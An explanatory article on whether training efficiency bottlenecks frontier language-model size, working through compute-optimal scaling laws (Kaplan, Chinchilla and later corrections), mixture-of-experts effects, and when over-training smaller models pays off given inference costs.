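# Does training efficiency limit the size of frontier AI models? Compute-optimal scaling and over-training

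## What is being claimed about training efficiency and model scale?

Training efficiency is the model quality a developer gets from each unit of chips, time or money spent on training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It has improved a great deal. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

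One common view is that improvements in training efficiency largely determine how large and capable the leading language models become, because a developer that trains models more cheaply can afford to train a better one. Others doubt this, mainly because developers also have to pay to run their models after training. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them are called labs.

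### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers, and N is the number of parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely.

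The loss is the model's average error in these predictions, and lower is better. For a single token, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.3.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict general text, often trillions of tokens. For a large commercial model, this may take months. The pretrained model can continue a passage but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers follow pretraining with post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, tune it further towards answers that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic checker rewards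 correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model generates its answer one token at a time.

### What training and running a model cost

Researchers measure compute, the amount of arithmetic a computer does, in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running the trained model (inference) takes about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counted compute this way and helped make scaling a quantitative subject.

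The online guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives both rules from matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all of the computation. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This requires two more multiplications of the same size for every matrix in the network. One gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, and the other gives the derivative with respect to the matrix's input, which is needed to calculate the derivatives for the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, bringing the total for training to 6N.

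Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. Generating a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10⁹ × 500, or 10¹², operations. Excluding the compute used to read the questions, serving 120 million such answers would take as much compute as training the model. A popular product may serve that many within days, but a small private model is unlikely to.

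According to EleutherAI's *transformer math*, training compute equals the number of chips, times the speed each chip actually achieves, times the length of the run. The example above therefore takes 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, on 100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The rules leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model, the series to which the guide belongs, estimates that attention takes more compute than the rest of the model once the text is longer than eight times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). For a width of about 8,000, that is roughly 64,000 tokens, so the omission matters little for ordinary pretraining but more for very long documents.

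For mixture-of-experts models, N in both rules means the active parameters, those used to process any one token. The layers of these models contain many alternative blocks, called "experts", and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them, typically two. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion, but the chips must still hold all 100 billion in memory.

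### The meanings of scale, efficiency and bottleneck

People use "scale" for a model's parameters, for its training compute and, loosely, for its capability. A model can be larger in one of these senses but not in another. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two models from the AI company DeepMind that used the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens; Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests with a quarter of the parameters. A claim that efficiency leads to "larger models" may therefore be right about compute or capability but wrong about parameters. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has since become the usual rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of training compute.

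Capability is also harder to measure than the other two. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from performance, meaning a directly measurable quantity such as loss. Performance improves continuously with better training, but the ability to solve a given kind of real problem may appear abruptly.

Training efficiency has three sources. Faster chips perform more operations per second or per dollar. Better use of chips brings their actual speed closer to their rated speed, such as by cutting the time they spend waiting for data. Better algorithms, which here include better model designs and training methods, reach the same quality with fewer operations. In the 50-minute example, the run would take 25 minutes if the chips had twice the rated speed and still reached the same fraction of it, or if the algorithm needed half the operations. Buying another 100 chips would also cut the run to 25 minutes,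 but through extra spending rather than greater efficiency.

The distinction matters because much of the historical growth in compute came from spending. The research organisation Epoch AI found that total training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Each year, the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Better use of chips added perhaps 1.1-fold, an estimate based on only 22 models. The breakdown excludes algorithmic improvements because they change what an operation achieves rather than how many operations a lab can perform.

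A constraint is a bottleneck if loosening it would change the outcome appreciably. A lab may keep every training chip busy and still build a model of the same size after its training efficiency doubles, if something else limits the model to that size. An outcome can also have more than one bottleneck. Training efficiency is therefore a bottleneck if improving it alone would make the next frontier models appreciably larger or more capable.

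### The argument in four premises

The case for answering yes has four premises:

1. A model's capability rises with its training compute.
2. Labs have less training compute than they could use.
3. A gain in training efficiency works like extra training compute.
4. Labs would spend the gain on larger or more capable models.

If all four hold, more efficient training leads to larger or more capable frontier models, and training efficiency is a bottleneck. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated nearly the whole argument in the 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which he wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model at low cost.

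The link between compute and capability has broad statistical support. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Across the whole sample, ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The paper calculated compute as 6ND, so these figures leave out most of the compute labs use in post-training.

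Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score and found that it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The central estimate of k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate comes from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series, and it varies considerably between generations. The logarithm matters more than the exact value of k, because each further step in capability requires a multiple of the previous compute, so a small gain in efficiency adds little capability.

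Reporting from 2026 suggests that even the richest labs ration compute. According to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article by Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Google cut the computing allocation of one of his teams in favour of another project, and Shazeer left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

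Meanwhile, spending has risen very fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Neither piece of evidence isolates training, since labs need the same chips for research and for serving customers. It is also unclear what is scarce. Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If the shortage is of chips or electricity, cheaper chips would help less than using existing chips more efficiently.

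The compute-equivalent gain formalizes the equivalence between efficiency and compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as follows. If an old training method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f. In the equation above, better algorithms raise b, and raising b by Δb has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k).

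The equivalence is less exact in practice, because f can depend on how much compute a lab has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more compute. Their models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the pattern to frontier models is a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds there, the same idea would raise efficiency more for a lab with more compute.

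Pilz and colleagues point out that better efficiency has two effects. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can buy (the performance effect). A lab can therefore use the gain to save money or to get a better model for the same spending.

Amodei is emphatic that frontier labs use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to cut spending. In the essay's example, an innovation that doubles efficiency lets a company spend $5 million instead of $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. Companies put the savings back into training because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them, and "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". Amodei has direct knowledge of how one such lab spends its money. But the essay also argues for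 export controls on chips, and that case would be weaker if efficiency reduced demand for them. Amodei's claim is about smarter models, which need not have more parameters.

Away from the frontier, developers have used some of the efficiency gain to make smaller models. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period they studied.

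Over-training, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, challenges the argument. Meta over-trained Llama 3 because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If labs choose smaller models even when their training budgets could afford larger ones, then inference cost may be what limits model size, and more efficient training might not make models any larger.

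## How large should a model be for a given training budget?

Whether a model is over-trained depends on the best size for its training budget. Training compute is about 6ND, so a lab with a fixed budget can double the parameters (N) only by halving the tokens (D). A very large model is therefore trained on too little text, while a very small one has too few parameters to make full use of its training text. The compute-optimal size is between these extremes. The first influential estimate of it was badly wrong, and for about two years developers built models that were too large for their budgets.

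### From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a lab should therefore make its model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Larger models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level that unlimited training would reach.

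Kaplan and colleagues themselves noticed that, if the trend continued far enough, the predicted loss would fall below what such a small amount of data could support. They concluded that the trend had to break down by about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

Meanwhile, developers added parameters but kept the amount of training data roughly the same. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, or 0.5 per parameter.

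Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the advice in 2022. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
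- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs. This gave C^0.46.

All three imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. A direct test at 10²¹ FLOP also supported the new estimate. A model with 2.8 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, which was close to the size that Kaplan's law recommended.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's training budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this at large scale, they built Chinchilla at the top of that range. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it scored 65.1% compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

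The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and its training data, being four times as large, was more likely to include some of the test material. There was also only one pair of runs, because training at this scale is so expensive. Still, neither the optimizer nor the test material seems likely to account for such a wide lead from a model a quarter of the size.

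The result made very large models look much less attractive. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be compute-optimal only if it were trained on about 21 trillion tokens, using over 200 times Gopher's compute.

### The loss law and its optimum

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

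E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from finished training runs. Both exponents are roughly a third, so doubling the parameters reduces A/N^α by only about a fifth.

The best N and D for a budget C follow in four steps.

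1. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

   L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

2. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

   −αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

3. Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives a simple condition:

   αA/N^α = βB/D^β

4. Solving for N, and then for D, gives:

   N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

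The condition in step 3 means that, at the optimum, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If one of them helped more, the lab could lower the loss by moving compute towards it. Step 4 shows that parameters and tokens grow together, both as the square root of compute when α and β are equal.

The best available constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla's training run, which roughly matched Gopher's budget, used 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.88 × 10²³, FLOP. For that budget:

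- C/6 is 9.8 × 10²².
- αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so G = (0.2198)^1.401, or about 0.120.
- The exponent β/(α+β) is 0.5126, so N is about 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or 73 billion parameters.
- D is 9.8 × 10²² divided by 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.34 trillion tokens.

The ratio is 18 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. The predicted loss is 1.974, made up of 1.817 for E, 0.080 for the parameter term and 0.076 for the data term. Scaling can reduce only the last two terms, which account for about 8% of the loss, so the comparisons between model sizes below all concern that part.

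### What was wrong with the original fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants instead imply 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens for the same budget, or 59 tokens per parameter. This was odd because the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. Refitting the formula to them gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. They also found two mistakes in the original:

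- The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were on a scale that triggered the program's stopping rule too early. They later confirmed this.
- The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The difference looks trivial, but the formula raises a number of around a hundred billion to that power, which makes the data term about 13% too large.

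The early stopping also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The larger disagreement, between C^0.73 and C^0.50, had other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that one was the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length.

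Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found it mostly wrong. They reproduced Kaplan's experiment on two datasets, with models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected its faults one at a time. The table shows the exponent for model size after each correction.

| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
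|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the last layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for each token. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, this omission understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to train for longer than they should have to get past it. Every model also processed about half a million tokens between updates, so a small model on a small budget received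 only a few hundred updates.

All three faults distorted the results for small models most, which made the best size seem to grow too quickly. The learning-rate schedule, by contrast, barely changed the exponent, and the final setup matched Hoffmann's law without lowering the learning rate at all. (Lowering it still gives a better model.)

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a simpler explanation. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's law, with the corrected constants, to simulate what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured, and got an exponent of 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent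 of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

Both accounts attribute the discrepancy at least partly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted small models. They differ partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 after allowing for batch size (the number of tokens between updates). Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 figure, whereas Porian and colleagues start from 0.88 and need the warm-up to explain the rest of the discrepancy.

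Hoffmann's parameter counts also have a problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the reported model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes they calculated from the models' dimensions. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used. When they deliberately multiplied every size by the same factor, the ratio changed, but how it varied with budget did not. Subtracting a fixed number of parameters from every model, which is roughly the effect of ignoring embeddings, made larger budgets appear to need fewer tokens per parameter, the same direction as Kaplan's error.

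### How much the wrong size costs

Near the optimum, changing the model size has little effect on loss. The table below uses the corrected constants, with compute fixed at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column shows how much of that compute a model of the ideal size would need to reach the same loss.

| Size relative to the optimum | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Compute an ideal model would need |
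|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 18 billion | 5.4 trillion | 294 | 1.993 | 52% |
| Half | 37 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 1.979 | 84% |
| Optimal | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 | 100% |
| Double | 146 billion | 0.67 trillion | 4.6 | 1.979 | 84% |
| Four times | 292 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.1 | 1.994 | 51% |

Training a model at half or twice the ideal size raises the loss by only 0.005, equivalent to wasting 16% of the compute. At a quarter or four times the ideal size, about half the compute is wasted. The bottom row is close to Gopher's actual size and data, so by this estimate changing Gopher into Chinchilla lowered the loss about as much as doubling Gopher's training compute would have.

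Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed the flatness, but they measured it differently, as the extra compute a model of the wrong size needs to reach the same loss as the ideal one. They found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size need at most 20% more compute. The corrected Chinchilla constants give fairly similar figures of 12% at 0.6 times the ideal size and 19% at 2.2 times.

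The compute needed to reach a given loss rises steeply as a model shrinks below the ideal size. A model half that size needs 26% more compute, and one a quarter of that size needs about 4.5 times the compute and 18 times the tokens. The quarter-size model needs so many tokens because its parameter term alone is 0.130, which leaves only about 0.027 for the data term if the two are to add up to the same 0.157.

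Because models of quite different sizes reach nearly the same loss with the same training budget, researchers cannot locate the optimal size very precisely by experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Why 20 tokens per parameter is not a constant

The ratio of 20 applies to one kind of model trained on one kind of text. It depends on A, B, α and β, any of which can change with the data or the model's design.

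Better data should lower the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. Suppose cleaner text made every token as useful as two tokens were before. With the corrected constants, the best model for a given budget would be 43% larger and train on 30% fewer tokens, so the ratio would fall from 18 to 9.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that higher-quality data favoured larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. They reported an exponent of 0.578 for one of their datasets, OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's figure was higher because the dataset was so small that the models trained on the same text repeatedly. The safest course for a lab is to run the experiment on its own data, as Meta did before choosing the size of its largest Llama 3 model.

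Mixture-of-experts models change the ratio more clearly, because they leave many of their parameters unused for any given token. The proportion left unused is the model's sparsity. *SMELT* (2026) adapts the Chinchilla formula by replacing the parameter count, N, with the compute per token and making the parameter term shrink as sparsity rises. The term shrinks because a sparser model stores more parameters for the same compute per token. With a sparser model, a lab therefore gets better results from a given training budget by spending less compute on each token and training on more tokens.

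As a rough estimate, if the unused experts made each active parameter as useful as two, the best model would have 29% fewer active parameters and be trained on 40% more tokens. The number of tokens per active parameter would double from 18 to 36.

Experiments support the direction of the shift. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that as the number of experts rises, the best model for a given budget has fewer active parameters and more training tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found at five budgets that higher sparsity reduces the best number of active parameters, raises the best number of total parameters and lowers the loss. Making a model sparser can therefore increase the memory it needs while reducing its compute per token.

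*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) kept the compute per token constant and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256. The sparsest models, which activated only 0.8% of their experts, had the lowest loss at every budget tested, and their advantage grew with the budget. However, the largest budget was 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. The unused experts also take up memory, which a compute budget does not include.

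*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, with an ideal active share of 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters in total and 22% for one with 671 billion. But these figures are for a fixed total size and don't account for the extra compute needed to activate more parameters. The last gains before the ideal share are small and take a lot of compute, so the paper treats lower shares as reasonable in practice.

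For mixture-of-experts models, a tokens-per-parameter figure can count either all the parameters or only the active ones. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, that is trained on 2 trillion tokens has 20 tokens per total parameter and 200 per active parameter. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) counted total parameters and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. Below that ratio, reasoning got worse, whereas tasks that depend on memorised facts benefit from extra parameters. The best ratio therefore depends on what the model is for, and is not always the one that gives the lowest loss.

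Leaving attention out of the compute estimate also matters more when a model has few active parameters, so *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) adds attention's compute separately.

The Chinchilla formula may also need changing. In it, extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) lets the benefit of data depend on model size, as Kaplan's original formula did. On one large collection of training runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds and the error in predicting longer training by more than half. The improvement was slight for the most distant predictions.

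Predictions are also less reliable if all the runs used to fit a law have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that, when fitted this way, the Chinchilla formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's formula explained 50%. A lab that plans to train well past 20 tokens per parameter should therefore include heavily over-trained models in its experiments.

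### What the law leaves out

The law accounts only for training compute. Running the 73-billion-parameter model from the worked example takes about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The half-size model in the table takes half as many, and its loss is only 0.005 higher.

Kaplan and colleagues mentioned in an appendix that a smaller model is useful once one considers the cost of inference, and Hoffmann and colleagues listed lower inference costs among Chinchilla's advantages, but neither team included inference when calculating the best model size. A lab that expects heavy use has a good reason to choose a model smaller than the compute-optimal size. How much smaller depends largely on how many tokens the model will process after training.

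## When does it pay to train a smaller model for longer?

A model smaller than the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss if the lab trains it on enough extra text. Training then costs more, but each token the model later processes costs less. According to van Duijn and colleagues, developers who expect many requests often make this trade, training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

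### Matching the loss with fewer parameters

For the 73-billion-parameter model that is compute-optimal for Gopher's budget, the parameter term of the loss is 0.0803 and the data term 0.0764, or 0.1567 together. A model of half the size reaches the same loss as follows:

1. Halving N multiplies the parameter term by 2^0.3478, or 1.273, which raises it to 0.1022.
2. The data term must therefore fall to 0.1567 − 0.1022, or 0.0545.
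3. The data term is proportional to D^(−0.3658), so D must grow by a factor of (0.0764/0.0545)^(1/0.3658), or about 2.52, to 3.4 trillion tokens.
4. Half the parameters and 2.52 times the tokens make 1.26 times the training compute.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The figures are calculated from the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published, and nobody has trained this series of models. "Served tokens" are those the model reads or writes for its users. At the break-even number of served tokens, the smaller model has saved as much compute in inference as its extra training used. The last column gives the demand at which that size needs less total compute than any other.

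| Size relative to the optimum | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Break-even (served tokens) | Best size at (served tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.00× | – | 0 |
| Three quarters | 55 billion | 1.8 trillion | 34 | 1.03× | 0.5 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Half | 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 93 | 1.26× | 2.1 trillion | 8 trillion |
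| One third | 24 billion | 8.4 trillion | 350 | 2.1× | 6.6 trillion | 47 trillion |
| One quarter | 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5× | 19 trillion | 260 trillion |
| One fifth | 15 billion | 94 trillion | 6,500 | 14× | 66 trillion | 2,100 trillion |

Matching the optimal model with a slightly smaller one takes little extra training compute, but the extra compute grows quickly as the model shrinks. Removing the first quarter of the parameters adds only 3% to the training compute, but going from a quarter of the optimal size to a fifth triples it. At 10.7 billion parameters, about a seventh of the optimal size, the parameter term of the loss alone reaches 0.1567, so no amount of data would be enough to match the optimal model.

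*Go smol or go home* (de Vries, 2023) makes the same calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. The extra training compute was 2.8% at three quarters of the optimal size, 20% at half and 188% at a quarter. It also shows that these percentages are the same for every training budget, so the compute column in the table also applies to much larger models.

De Vries placed the "critical model size" at about 30% of the compute-optimal size, where training takes roughly twice as much compute. De Vries meant this as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard limit. For labs that did not need the smallest possible model, de Vries suggested 40–60% of the optimal size, which takes 10–42% more compute.

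### The break-even point

The break-even point for the half-size model takes three steps:

- Its training takes 7.40 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.88 × 10²³, an extra 1.52 × 10²³.
- At 2N operations per served token, having 36.5 billion fewer parameters saves 7.3 × 10¹⁰ operations on each one.
- Dividing the extra training by the saving per token gives 2.1 × 10¹², or about 2 trillion served tokens.

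A small company might never serve the 2.1 trillion tokens needed to break even, but a large one can do so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, it would reach 2.1 trillion in three weeks. By October 2026, other companies' software was sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Alphabet's paid interface, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That rate would reach the break-even point in a little over an hour, although the traffic is spread over all of Alphabet's models.

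At any budget, the half-size model breaks even once the lab expects to serve about 1.6 tokens for every token in the compute-optimal training run.

Breaking even only makes the half-size model better than the compute-optimal one. To find the best size of all, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, changed what the lab is trying to minimise. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Databricks, fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's lifetime:

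minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

D_inf is the number of served tokens and ℓ is the loss the lab wants. At the best size, the two terms of the loss satisfy:

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/3D)

If nobody uses the model, the last bracket equals 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary compute-optimal condition. As demand grows, the bracket grows, and the best model has fewer parameters and more training data. The 3 appears because training on a token takes three times as many operations as serving one. Sardana and colleagues proved that the equations have no general algebraic solution, so they solved them numerically.

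The half-size model in the example meets the condition at about 8 trillion served tokens. At that volume, its lifetime compute is about a quarter lower than that of the 73-billion-parameter model.

Sardana and colleagues find that the best model size and the amount of training data depend on how many tokens the model will serve. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more data. If the target is the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and the expected demand is 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28% of the compute. *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, by Sardana, Portes and Doubov, uses as its main example a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces a 13-billion-parameter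 one. The smaller model trains on 2.1 times the data and saves 17% at 2 trillion served tokens.

These results use Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which overestimate the optimal amount of training data even before accounting for inference. The paper's 70-billion-parameter "Chinchilla-style" model trains on 4.26 trillion tokens, three times as many as the real Chinchilla. With a baseline that already trains on so much data, a smaller model has to serve more tokens before it becomes worthwhile, so the paper probably understates the advantage of small models.

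### Counting dollars instead of operations

An operation usually costs more in inference than in training. During training, chips typically reach 40–60% of their rated speed. When a model writes an answer, it produces tokens one after another, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite figures as low as 1% of rated speed for this step. Reading the user's question is much more efficient because the model can process all of the question's tokens at once. Labs can also reduce the cost of each operation by storing the finished model's parameters at lower precision.

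Sardana and colleagues added these differences to their objective, with rental prices of $1.50 an hour for training chips and $1.10 for inference chips. They assumed 50% utilisation for training and for processing input, and 1% for generating output. An average request had 70 tokens of input and 215 of output.

Counting dollars instead of operations changes the answer a great deal. At 2 trillion served tokens, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more. At 10 trillion, the model that minimises operations has 41.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.9 trillion tokens, and saves 12% of the operations, while the one that minimises cost has 21.5 billion parameters, trained on 27 trillion tokens, and saves 54% of the cost.

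The paper's best-known advice is that labs expecting about a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. A billion requests of average length come to 285 billion tokens. If the lab wants to minimize operations, that is far too few to justify the half-size model in the worked example. At Sardana and colleagues' prices, however, that model breaks even at roughly 150 billion tokens, or a little over half a billion requests. For a model of this size, the advice therefore holds only if the lab wants to minimize dollars spent rather than operations.

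The break-even point also depends on the 1% utilisation figure, which is typical of chips that handle only a few requests at a time. A busy service can process many requests together and reach much higher utilisation. If utilisation when writing answers were 10%, the break-even point would rise back to about 1.4 trillion tokens.

If the price of a training operation halved and the price of inference stayed the same, the break-even point would halve too. So for a given quality and demand, making only training cheaper is a reason to use a smaller model. Faster chips that cut both costs by the same proportion don't change the best size.

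### Do small models keep improving?

Most of the runs used to fit the Chinchilla constants had fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. The half-size model in the table, at 93, is just inside that range, but the smaller models are far outside it.

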